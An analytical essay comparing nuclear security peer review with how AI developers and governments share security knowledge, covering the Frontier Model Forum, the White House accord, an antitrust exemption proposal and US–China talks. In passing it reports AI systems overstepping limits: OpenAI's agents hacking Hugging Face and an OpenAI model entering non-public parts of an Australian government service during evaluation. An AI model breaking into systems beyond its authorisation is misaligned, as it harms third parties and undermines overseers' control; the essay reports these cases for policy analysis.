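A nuclear site that hosts an ineffective review will probably still go ten years without a serious incident, and may credit the reviewers. This is a good reason to be sceptical when any organisation, nuclear or AI, cites a decade without a serious incident as proof of its security.

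### What a ranking of countries can add

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's index scores countries on nuclear security using public information about laws, regulations and international commitments, so it can help researchers check whether a country adopted a missing rule after a review mission. They could then compare adoption dates across several countries to see whether hosts fill such gaps sooner than others.

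The index can give a country credit for requiring alarms, but it cannot show whether the alarms at a particular site work or whether guards follow the rules. The Y-12 break-in showed how far security at a site can fall short of what is required. The index also gives countries credit for peer review, so countries that host reviews would tend to score a little higher even if the reviewers' advice had no effect. A researcher would have to remove those points before comparing these countries with others.

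Changes in what governments publish can also distort countries' scores. The Hiroshima survey, which also rates countries largely from public information, found that they have gradually released less about how they apply the IAEA's recommendations since the last summit in 2016. A country that stops publishing may lose points even if its security has not changed, or keep a high score because outsiders do not know that its security has deteriorated.

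### A study that would settle more

The IAEA could go through the reports it already holds from every follow-up mission and count the recommendations that hosts had completed, partly completed, rejected or ignored. It could publish the combined totals without naming any country. Data on how long each type of change took, and whether hosts had completed the expensive recommendations or mainly the cheap ones, would be especially useful.

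The IAEA already evaluates some of its other work. It says it tests participants' knowledge before and after selected training courses, then asks them six months later how they have used what they learned. It has also assessed several of its professional networks, its incident database and its equipment loans. It does not name IPPAS among the programmes it has evaluated. Extending these evaluations to peer review would cost little compared with running the missions.

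Researchers could use these counts to tell whether hosts took the advice, but they would need a fair comparison group to tell whether it made hosts more secure. In 2016 the agency had requests from 11 countries for missions over the next couple of years, about three years' work at its average pace. If it has a similar queue now, it could draw lots to decide which countries go first. Researchers could then compare the countries already reviewed with those still waiting. All of them would have volunteered, so differences in willingness would matter much less.

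Every country in the study should assess itself at the start. Otherwise, researchers might credit the foreign visitors with improvements that came from preparing for the visits. National inspectors would then run the same simple tests in every country, before the first missions and again a year or two after them. They could try a cancelled pass at a gate, set off a sensor to see whether a guard responds, and check how long broken cameras have waited for repair. An observer from another country could attend some of the tests to discourage leniency.

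Each site could keep its test results secret, because researchers would need only the combined figures for the reviewed and waiting groups, such as the share of tests that guards failed. If 40% of sites without a review failed a test and reviews reduced this to 20%, researchers would need about 80 reviewed sites and 80 others to have a good chance of detecting such a large improvement. At five missions a year with three sites each, reviewing 80 sites would take more than five years. The study would need still more sites because those in the same country share laws and habits.

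Researchers could get more comparisons by also choosing at random which sites within a country are reviewed, but that would miss part of the effect. If reviewers persuaded a government to change its rules, unreviewed sites would improve too, and the difference between them and the reviewed sites would shrink. Some governments would also refuse to let foreigners visit sites chosen at random. A study of willing countries would still be far better than the present evidence, though its results might not apply to governments that never invite reviewers.

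Interviews could help explain the results. In 2014, Matthew Bunn and Eben Harrell of Harvard surveyed nuclear security specialists in countries with weapons-usable material about what had driven changes in security over the previous 15 years. For each change, interviewers in a new survey could ask who first proposed it, when the money became available, and whether it was already planned when the reviewers arrived. They should check the answers against budgets and dated documents, since an official who arranged a mission has a reason to call it a success.

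AI developers could find out whether voluntary review improves security sooner than nuclear operators could. A harmless attempt to copy a marked file takes minutes, so a company could run hundreds of such tests in a year. It could randomly select which of several similar systems outside reviewers would examine first, then compare how often staff caught the attempts on each system.

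## Whether competing AI companies will share security knowledge

A company that tested its defences hundreds of times a year would soon learn which precautions work. Its rivals could use the same lessons, but it would have to decide whether to share them. That decision is harder for AI developers than for American nuclear utilities because AI developers compete for the same customers.

### What a company gains and risks by talking

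AI developers would gain from sharing security knowledge mainly because they face the same attackers. A spy agency that wants a leading model will probably try several developers, perhaps by sending the same fake job offers to engineers at each. If one developer recognises the trick, its warning could help the others the next day. Sending the warning takes little effort, since the developer has already dealt with the attempt, and it can expect warnings in return. A theft from one developer may also bring blame on the others, at least if criminals use the stolen model to cause visible harm.

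The risks depend on what the company reveals. If it describes how it stores its weights, a rival could learn how large the model is or how the company divides it among its computers. News of a mistake could reach customers, and a rival's sales staff would have good reason to pass it on.

Lawsuits are another worry. OpenAI faces a class action because its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots. If a developer told competitors that one of its access controls had been broken for six months, a claimant might use that message as evidence of negligence.

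These risks make it easier for companies to talk about attackers than about their own mistakes. Reporting a new group of hackers makes a developer look alert, but admitting that an alarm was broken makes it look careless. Peer reviewers spend much of their time looking for such faults, so what companies are most willing to share may not be what a review would find.

### Small developers and the weakest member

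A small developer usually has the most to learn from an exchange and the least to offer. Suppose a large company detects 40 serious break-in attempts each year, while a small one with three security staff detects four. If they tell each other everything, the small company receives ten warnings for every one it gives.

A company with weak security may leak what it learns. If six companies each had a 1% chance of losing a shared file to a spy in a given year, adding a seventh with a 10% chance would raise the risk of a leak from about 6% to about 15%. The six might reasonably refuse to admit the seventh, even if they want to help it.

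Excluding small developers also carries risks. A thief can do as much harm with a capable model stolen from a small developer as with one stolen from a large developer, and governments might respond by restricting all developers. Attackers may also practise on weakly defended companies first, so a small developer might be the first to see a new attack method. A sensible compromise would be to send small developers urgent warnings, which soon lose their value to a spy, and to share more only after they meet some basic security conditions.

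Smaller companies already resent being left out of other discussions. In August 2026 the White House met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies to discuss how the government would regulate the most advanced models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller AI labs were unhappy about the secrecy.

### What the Frontier Model Forum's members exchange

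The largest developers already have an exchange. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the risks of the most advanced AI. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the agreement covers three kinds of information. The last column of the table is a judgement based on the Forum's examples.

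| Category | The Forum's examples | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), poisoned training data | Misuse and tampering |
| Threats | Possible attackers, their methods, technical traces of their activity | Break-ins, including theft of weights |
| Capabilities of concern | Help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, cyber attacks, models acting on their own | Misuse and loss of control |

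The agreement also limits recipients to nine uses of the information, all for safety or security, such as detecting threats, testing models and repairing weaknesses in their own systems. A company could therefore use a rival's warning to fix a weakness in its network, but not to build a better product. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements keep the exchange confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with competition law, though it has not publicly explained how they work.

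In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and better safety protocols. The Forum also drew on the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which could serve harmless or dangerous purposes. It planned to try sharing with companies outside the Forum, starting with other leading developers.

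The Forum says the exchange led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it has published no figures. Outsiders cannot tell how many warnings members sent, or whether any of them concerned an attempt to steal weights. The Forum's examples are mostly about misuse. This fits the companies' incentives, because a jailbreak often works on several companies' models, so a warning about one is useful to all of them and does not embarrass any single company.

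The Forum's public work has a similar emphasis. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs up to the end of July 2026, and judging by their titles, only one is mainly about guarding a developer's own models. Another covers adversarial distillation, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training a second model on its answers, without obtaining the weights, and a third covers the security of AI agents. Five have biology in their titles, and most of the rest are about testing models or deciding how much risk is acceptable. Members may say more in private about protecting weights.

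The one brief on guarding models is the Frontier Model Forum's *Foundational Security Practices*, from July 2024. It recommends that developers encrypt stored weights, give staff only the access they need, watch for unusual behaviour by employees, and have testers attack their systems. It also recommends requiring at least two administrators for critical tasks, much as some nuclear sites require two people for sensitive work. It adds that independent audits can help a company find gaps, even where no law requires them.

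Most of this advice is sound, but it leaves a lot for each company to decide. The brief does not specify which attackers a developer should be able to stop, or whether copying the weights counts as a critical task. The Forum called it the first in a series that would go into more depth. Two years later, the only newer brief with security practices in its title was the one about AI agents.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

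In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum distinguished three activities that people often confuse. Suppose a developer catches an intruder copying files. Incident response is the urgent work of removing the intruder, finding out what they took and repairing the damage. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a government body, usually because a law requires it. Information sharing is a continuing exchange in which the developer might tell other companies what tools the intruder used, and later learn from them about attacks they have faced.

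The Forum's main worry is that information sharing could trigger a duty to report. If mentioning a near miss at a meeting obliged a company to file a government report, its lawyers would tell staff to keep quiet. This concern is reasonable for minor incidents but would be a poor reason to keep a serious theft from the authorities. The Forum also has an interest in keeping reporting duties narrow, because the largest developers fund it.

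Even with better rules for sharing information, a company can also share only what it knows. At Y-12, part of a security device had failed and nobody knew when. No warning system between weapons sites could have passed on news of the failure, but a visitor who asked for a proper test might have discovered it.

### The company talks and the White House accord

Cooperation between AI companies became a political issue in September 2026. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging restraint in developing the most advanced systems, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI quickly supported it. Three days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks.

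Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that Lehane cited airlines as an industry where competitors help one another with safety. Anthropic and Google did not immediately comment. In his reported remarks, Lehane did not indicate that the talks covered the theft of weights.

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. All of the signatory companies except Nvidia and xAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon and Microsoft are also members but did not sign the accord.

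Trump published the accord on the social network Truth Social. It is two pages long, and one page is for signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should establish:

1. Internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and to keep them from hacking into other systems.
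2. An internal team to check that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board to receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company fixes what they find.

The second, third and fourth layers could help with a problem at Y-12, where contractors' favourable reports about themselves went up the hierarchy without a real check. But the first layer determines what the others examine, and it covers how the models behave and what harm they could do. Mascellino does not mention theft of the weights in describing any of the layers. A board could ask its auditor to examine that too, though the accord does not seem to require it.

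The companies also promised to meet regularly to work out common standards and good practice for AI safety. This part of the accord most resembles WINS, and it could eventually matter more than the four layers if the companies send their security staff as well as their chief executives.

The accord creates no new legal duties. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, but committed to them either way. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026), told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other." But the four layers don't let any company inspect another. Each company examines itself, brings in an outside auditor and reports to its own board.

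Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). By early December there appeared to be no public account of the regular meetings on best practice. The companies may have met privately, but outsiders would not know who attended or whether anyone discussed protecting weights.

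### Competition law and the Banks–Schiff proposal

American antitrust law forbids rivals to make agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. Warning a competitor about a group of hackers should be legally safe, because it takes nothing away from customers. An agreement to hold back new models until every company had better security is riskier, even if the delay is wise, because customers would have to wait. Companies might also face legal trouble if they agreed to stop buying software from a supplier that was slow to fix flaws, because the supplier could call this a boycott.

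Lehane said OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver to coordinate with Anthropic and Google on safety. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, was more cautious. He told a House subcommittee in June that companies needed clear guidance about what security information they could share under antitrust and export control law (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He also wanted policymakers to strengthen existing exchanges before creating new ones.

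Both positions are reasonable. The Forum's members have shared information since 2025 without a special exemption, so the law evidently does not stop them. But when lawyers are unsure what the law allows, they may remove useful details from a warning or delay it until it is out of date.

American regulators do not seem eager to intervene. In August 2026 Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, called competition among developers of large language models "pretty ferocious" and saw bigger risks to competition in chips, power and construction (Broadband Breakfast, *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream*, 2026). But a later chair might take a different view, and private companies can also bring antitrust cases.

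Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrow exemption. They submitted it on 13 July 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and the text is in the Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 801* (2026), after an unrelated resolution. It would protect two kinds of cooperation:

- **Exchanging information or assistance** about serious AI security risks, in good faith and exclusively to reduce those risks.
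- **Coordinating a delay or limit** on developing, testing or releasing AI, if the companies first send the Attorney General a written notice that explains the risk and the scope of the restriction.

The proposal deals with theft more directly than the White House accord. Its definition of unauthorised access includes copying model weights, extracting a model's abilities by querying it many times, and planting hidden flaws in a model or its training data. "Assistance" includes personnel, so the exemption could apply to a company that lent a security specialist to review a rival's defences.

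Unauthorised access would qualify only if it benefits certain foreign adversaries or creates a substantial risk of severe harm, such as help with weapons or damage to critical infrastructure. If an ordinary criminal copied a weaker model to sell it, companies that discussed the case might not be covered.

The exemption for exchanging information also offers limited protection, because companies could still be sued and would then have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of the exchange had another purpose. Companies that receive information would need internal controls to limit other uses of it. The exemption would not permit price-fixing, boycotts or dividing up the market, so companies could warn one another about the slow software supplier but probably could not agree to drop it.

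It is unclear whether the proposal is still in the defence bill. The Senate ordered the July amendment to "lie on the table", the usual way to hold a proposal for possible action. On 15 September, Claims Journal cited an unnamed person saying that the bill now included the exemption. Two days later, Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, wrote that senators "had secured" it earlier in the year. The past tense and the word "sought" in the headline suggest that the bill may no longer include it.

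By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed the Senate version, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). In early December, The Washington Sun reported that Congress was still considering stricter chip export controls for the bill, so the text was not final. No later report seems to cover what happened to the exemption. If it is still in the bill, it has a better chance of becoming law than most AI proposals, because Congress passes a defence bill every year and has struggled to agree on any separate AI law.

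### What nuclear reviews have that these arrangements lack

An exemption would let companies cooperate more closely but would not make them do so. Their current arrangements lack most of the steps in nuclear peer review that reveal unwelcome facts.

| Arrangement | Do outsiders visit? | Are there written findings? | Does anyone check later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPPAS | Yes, for about two weeks | Yes, a confidential report to the host | Only if the host asks |
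| INPO | Yes, about every two years | Yes, with a grade after some visits | Yes, continuously |
| Frontier Model Forum exchange | No visits announced | None announced about a member's own security | No checks announced |
| White House accord | An outside auditor assesses the controls | Reports to a board committee | The board committee should |

Visits matter because a company's description of its security may be outdated or too favorable. An engineer might sincerely tell colleagues at the Forum that every transfer of weights needs two approvals, but a visitor who checked the records might find six transfers with only one.

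Written findings make an awkward conversation harder to forget and give the next visitor a list to check. The Forum's members have nothing comparable, at least in public. A member can ignore a warning, and the company that sent it may never know.

The accord does better here because it calls for an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for fixing problems. But the auditor doesn't work at another AI company, so no other company learns from the visit. Finland sends specialists on IPPAS missions partly to bring back ideas, and INPO's reviewers return to jobs at their own plants. AI companies could get some of this benefit if their auditors compiled an anonymous list of common problems.

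### How far the cooperation might go

Optimists can point out that the companies moved quickly and without any law requiring it. They launched the Forum in July 2023 and signed the sharing agreement 20 months later, whereas the Amendment to the nuclear Convention took nearly 11 years just to enter into force. IPPAS carried out only two missions in its first year, and WINS began with a few workshops and a pilot programme, so a modest exchange of jailbreaks could also grow into something more useful. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta similarly called the White House accord "a start" when speaking to reporters.

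Sceptics think the companies are promising to do what they would have done anyway. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, thinks that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the risks. A pledge can also make legislation less likely, because a government that opposes it can cite the pledge as proof that no law is needed.

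Six competitors have found a way to warn one another about jailbreaks and dangerous capabilities, and they seem to think it worth continuing. This gives the optimists a fair case on misuse, but it is only weak evidence that companies will also share how they protect model weights. Trust may grow with practice, but a company that tells rivals about a jailbreak reveals little about itself, while one that describes how it guards its weights could help both thieves and competitors.

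The Forum could make this easier to judge without exposing anyone by publishing how many warnings members exchanged each year, what share concerned attempts to steal models, and what share led a recipient to change something within six months. A thief would learn almost nothing from these figures. If very few warnings were about theft, customers and governments would know not to treat the exchange as protection for the weights.

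## Whether rival governments will cooperate on security

The six companies that share warnings through the Frontier Model Forum are all American. A criminal could do as much damage in the United States with a capable model stolen from a developer in Beijing as with one stolen from a developer in San Francisco, but American and Chinese developers appear to have no similar exchange with each other. Setting one up would probably require the consent of both governments, which suspect each other of spying.

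Nuclear specialists from rival countries have cooperated on security before. In the 1990s, American weapons laboratories helped Russian and Chinese laboratories protect nuclear material, even though the three countries' spies were trying to steal one another's weapons secrets.

### Laboratory exchanges with Russia and China

When the Soviet Union broke up, Russia inherited a huge stock of plutonium and highly enriched uranium and had little money to guard it. American officials feared that an unpaid guard or technician might sell some. From 1994, scientists from American and Russian weapons laboratories worked together on better ways to store and monitor the material, and on methods for checking that a country had dismantled its warheads. One of these programmes, the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, lasted until 2005. American and Chinese laboratories began a similar exchange in 1994.

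The scientists discussed procedures and general techniques under guidelines agreed in advance, and kept their weapon designs to themselves. For example, an American could explain how to seal a container so that nobody could open it unnoticed, without describing what was inside.

Checking warheads was harder, because the measurement itself could give away a secret. A full radiation reading of a closed container could confirm that it holds weapons-grade plutonium, but would also reveal details of the part's design. Specialists therefore developed "information barriers", which hide the reading and show only a green light for yes or a red one for no. The inspector has to trust the instrument, so both countries need to examine it before anyone uses it.

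It also helped that American and Soviet scientists had already met. In 1988 they visited each other's test sites to measure underground nuclear explosions in the Joint Verification Experiment. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) credits that experiment with helping to advance arms control agreements. It also describes how, in the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent a weapon from being detonated without authorisation. The early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons, and Americans were also safer when the Soviet arsenal was more secure.

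The Chinese exchange ended in 1999, after a US congressional committee led by Christopher Cox alleged that China had stolen American warhead designs. The committee's best-known allegation concerned the W-88, a compact warhead whose design seems to have leaked before the exchange began, so the scandal was poor evidence that secrets had leaked through the meetings. But officials could hardly defend visits by Chinese weapons scientists while newspapers were full of stories about Chinese spying.

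Cooperation sometimes survived spying. In February 1994 the FBI arrested Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who had sold secrets to Moscow for almost nine years, but American work with Russian laboratories continued. The most likely explanation is that Americans were much more afraid of poorly guarded Russian uranium than of poorly guarded Chinese uranium.

### Three countries at one table

In 2005 the United States and Russia issued a joint statement on nuclear security, which led to yearly workshops on best practice. Britain joined in 2008. The seventh workshop was a two-day meeting in Vienna in 2013, according to the NNSA, the agency responsible for America's nuclear weapons. Each country gave presentations on securing nuclear material, and the participants then discussed how to prevent theft.

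Senior security officials from the NNSA, Russia's state nuclear corporation Rosatom and the British Ministry of Defence led the three delegations. The meetings brought together technical experts and policy makers, so an expert who heard a good idea could recommend it on the spot to someone with the power to adopt it. But speakers chose what to present, so a workshop was unlikely to reveal a weakness that a country wanted to hide or had not noticed.

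The Vienna meeting was probably one of the last. Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, and relations collapsed. American legislators turned against paying for security work in Russia, and at the end of the year Russia told the United States that it would stop accepting American help at most of its sites. By then Russia could afford its own guards and disliked being treated as a country in need. As in the Chinese case, the work ended for political reasons, not because anyone had shown that the exchanges were helping thieves.

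An AI exchange between rivals would face the same danger. It could run well for years and then stop within months because of an unrelated war or spy scandal. Participants should therefore write down what they learn and put it into use as they go, since the exchange could end without a final meeting. American-funded alarms and fences stayed in place after the Americans left, although Russia then had to pay to maintain them.

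### What survived

Russian and American specialists still review other countries' security together. In late 2025 an IPPAS team spent 12 days in Bangladesh, where it visited a research reactor and Rooppur, a power plant that Russia is building. According to the trade journal NEI Magazine, Britain led the eight-member team, which also included experts from Australia, the Czech Republic, France, the Netherlands, Russia and the United States, and one IAEA employee.

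This cooperation requires much less of the two rivals than the old exchanges did. The Russian and American reviewers, both approved by Bangladesh, saw that country's defences rather than each other's. Each government also benefits if nobody steals material from a third country. Developers from rival countries might similarly find it easier to help a hospital or a small AI company elsewhere than to discuss their own defences.

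The team also needed an organisation that both countries belong to and trust to arrange the visit. The IAEA has no real counterpart in AI. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Its membership makes it an unlikely host for a joint Chinese and American team.

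Chinese and American experts also still meet unofficially to discuss nuclear security. NTI, a Chinese arms control association and China's State Nuclear Security Technology Center have brought them together several times since 2018. The experts last met in July 2026, at a training centre in Beijing that the two governments agreed in 2011 to build together. The centre opened in 2016 and teaches security staff from across the Asia-Pacific to test equipment, detect intruders and respond to attacks. Simon Thorpe of NTI doubts that the two governments could build such a centre today.

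The experts in Beijing agreed that people must stay involved wherever nuclear facilities use AI to make decisions, and that countries should give the IAEA the money and authority to govern AI's use in nuclear security. They also discussed how AI could test more realistic attack scenarios, and how it could help attackers damage critical systems. Thorpe thinks such meetings preserve cooperation when officials cannot talk. NTI helps run them, so it has an interest in this view, and experts who agree in private cannot commit their governments. But the meetings maintain contact between people who could restart official work quickly.

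### Helping to guard what you might want to steal

The nuclear exchanges depended on each government wanting the other's material kept from third parties. A terrorist with stolen Russian uranium might have attacked New York or Moscow. Neither government had much reason to steal uranium from the other, because both had more than they needed. So when American advice made a Russian vault harder to rob, both countries benefited, and the United States gave up nothing it wanted.

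This condition holds only partly for model weights. Both governments have good reason to keep criminals and terrorists from copying a model that could help them make a biological weapon. But Chinese intelligence might also want American weights, since a copy could save Chinese developers much time and money. American intelligence is presumably interested in unreleased Chinese models too.

Helping a rival secure its AI models can do a country more harm than good if the rival's spies also learn from the help. Suppose American specialists could teach a Chinese developer a method that would cut the yearly chance of criminals stealing its weights from 4% to 2%, and that such a theft would cost the United States $20 billion. Sharing the method would save Americans an expected $400 million a year. But if Chinese spies could learn enough from it to raise their yearly chance of stealing from an American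 developer from 10% to 11%, and that theft would cost the United States $50 billion, the expected loss would be $500 million a year. The United States would then be better off not sharing the method.

The figures are invented, but in the nuclear exchanges the second sum was close to zero. To make it small in AI, specialists would have to discuss only subjects that help a spy very little, such as how to survey staff about security. They would have to leave out how a company detects slow copying, even though sharing this would help against criminals.

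The two countries' needs also differ. China is promoting open models abroad, and a developer that publishes a model's weights doesn't need to learn how to keep them secret, though it may still want to protect its unreleased models, its training methods and the computers it trains on. American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models secret, so they risk more by discussing security frankly.

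Open models have already helped a defender in a rival country. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, its chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council that his team had tried to defend the company with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the work. According to Roytburg, the team used an open Chinese model instead. The model was already public, so nobody in China had to trust Hugging Face or show it anything secret.

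In May 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the United States and China would set up a protocol for AI safety and could talk because "we are in the lead" (*U.S. can hold AI talks with China*, 2026). A leading country may well feel confident enough to negotiate rules for using AI, but when the subject is theft, its lead is a reason for caution because it has more for its rival to steal.

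### What rivals could discuss more safely

Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks when rivals cooperate on AI safety research. The table applies them to work on protecting weights.

| Risk | How it might arise |
|---|---|
| AI becomes more capable everywhere | A method for running encrypted models also makes large models cheaper to run |
| The rival catches up | An engineer explains how a company stores its weights and reveals how it runs a very large model efficiently |
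| Other secrets leak | Visitors to a data centre see which security systems it uses |
| Someone uses the project to do harm | A participant hides a backdoor in security software that both sides adopt |

Of four possible areas of cooperation, they consider shared research infrastructure and joint testing of models relatively risky. They think it would be easier to write common protocols, or to research ways of verifying claims about AI systems, because rivals can do much of this with knowledge they already share.

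Their list of possible protocols includes standards for protecting weights. Companies would have to keep their own measures confidential, but researchers from rival countries could work together on encryption methods for very large models. They could also agree on how AI systems should connect to hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that hold encryption keys. Governments have long cooperated on encryption standards through international bodies while keeping their own systems private. Kerckhoffs's principle allows this, because it requires a system to stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public.

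Bucknall and colleagues also suggest joint research into how an outsider could verify that a company protects its model weights properly without having access to them. A country could build a weakness into these verification tools that let it pretend to comply, so the paper recommends developing them in the open and paying people who find flaws. Even so, a visit to a data centre to use the tools could reveal more than either government would like.

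The paper compares risks and does not try to measure benefits, so it can show that common standards are a fairly safe subject for cooperation but not that they would prevent many thefts. None of its 22 authors lists a Chinese institution, and Chinese specialists might rank the risks differently. For instance, they might worry that a standard written around American chips would leave China dependent on a supplier that Washington can cut off.

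A more basic objection is that security advice safe to give to a government suspected of theft should usually be safe to publish, and publishing is easier than organising talks with a rival. Talks are worthwhile mainly for things a document cannot provide, such as an agreed definition of a serious incident, or American and Chinese engineers who know each other well enough to telephone.

### How allies differ

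Allied governments can cooperate more closely than rivals because they mostly fear the same thieves. If American officials discover the internet addresses that a foreign spy agency is using against AI developers, they can share them with Britain, which can search its own networks for them. Sharing them with the suspected attacker would make them useless, because the attacker would switch to new ones. Britain and the United States also have long experience of protecting each other's classified information, and both have major AI developers to protect, including Google DeepMind in London.

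The United States and the United Kingdom already had a basis for cooperating on security. In 2024 their AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, agreed to work together on research, safety evaluations and guidance. Under the agreement, described in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, the two governments promised to share information and exchange expert staff. Its stated purpose was the safety of AI models rather than the prevention of theft. But someone who has spent a year at the other institute will know whom to ask about a security problem, as the nuclear scientists did.

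Workshops like the yearly nuclear ones would suit allies better than rivals. American and British officials could bring together the security chiefs of their leading developers for two days to discuss recent attacks in detail. They would still have to limit what they shared, because spies can steal information from an ally, and an ally's officials may be tempted to pass a useful training method to a company at home. Export controls can also hinder these exchanges, as they have hindered INPO's work with foreign nuclear operators.

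### The American–Chinese AI dialogue

Official talks between the United States and China have so far dealt more with how AI behaves and how governments use it than with theft. The two governments held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, according to Bucknall and colleagues, their leaders agreed to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control.

Talks between China and the US on AI resumed in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI, evidently meaning the first within trade negotiations, since Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) places it alongside discussions of tariffs and investment. In the nuclear exchanges, by contrast, laboratory scientists did much of the work. Trade negotiators can exchange a concession on AI for one on tariffs, but they are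 less likely to know what makes a model hard to steal.

Later that month Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), but China's own announcement called it AI (quoted in ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The name matters much less than the definition of an incident, which the two governments will also need to agree on.

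By mid-November the United States and China had not publicly explained which incidents would qualify, who would staff the channel or what either side should do after a warning. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria a government could mistake a technical accident for an attack. This is a realistic worry. In June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during internal training and evaluation. If it had entered a Chinese ministry's network, officials there might reasonably have suspected American intelligence agencies.

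People outside government have proposed more ambitious uses for the talks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information, much as the nuclear laboratories did. IFP, an American think tank, wants the two governments to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways to verify compliance. Neither proposal is mainly about protecting weights, though the verification tools could also help with that.

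Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and called this one of the trip's major achievements. Each country can keep such a promise without showing the other anything, so the promise is easier to make than an offer of security help, but harder to check. By early December there appeared to be no public account of a separate session of the AI dialogue.

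The same week showed how little the two governments trust each other. The US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent said that American developers had to stay ahead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyber attacks. Spying allegations involving Nvidia's former chief executive were also in the news, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), though Bessent said the leaders did not discuss them when they met. In 1999, such allegations ended the laboratory exchange with China. This time the leaders kept talking, but had not yet asked either country's developers to reveal anything.

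The incident channel could still help if criminals or terrorists stole a model that might help them build a weapon or attack critical infrastructure. Each government could promise to warn the other of such a theft. It would need to disclose only what the model can do and when it was stolen, not how the thieves got in. A government would have little reason to use the channel if it thought the other government had taken the weights, since that government would already know about the theft.

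## What a peer review of an AI developer would have to look like

Peer review is supposed to find security weaknesses before someone steals a model, whereas governments would use an incident channel only after a theft. Most published comparisons between AI and nuclear technology concern other matters, so the best way to judge whether nuclear-style peer review would work at an AI company is to plan a review step by step.

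### What researchers have made of the nuclear comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) is a systematic review of 43 works that are mainly about AI risks or governance and draw explicitly on nuclear history, theory or institutions. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the wider web by keyword for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, then followed up the reference lists. Hatz sorted the works into four groups: the early years of nuclear technology, international security strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation.

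Critics of the comparison point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Software is harder to detect and monitor than uranium. Private companies lead AI development, experts disagree about the risks, and the technology changes faster than institutions can respond. Hatz accepts these differences but still finds the comparison useful, partly because we can learn from working out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. This view is sensible, but the sample of works Hatz reviewed probably favours it, because it leaves out those that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case in enough depth, and people who think a comparison is worthless rarely write a case study of it.

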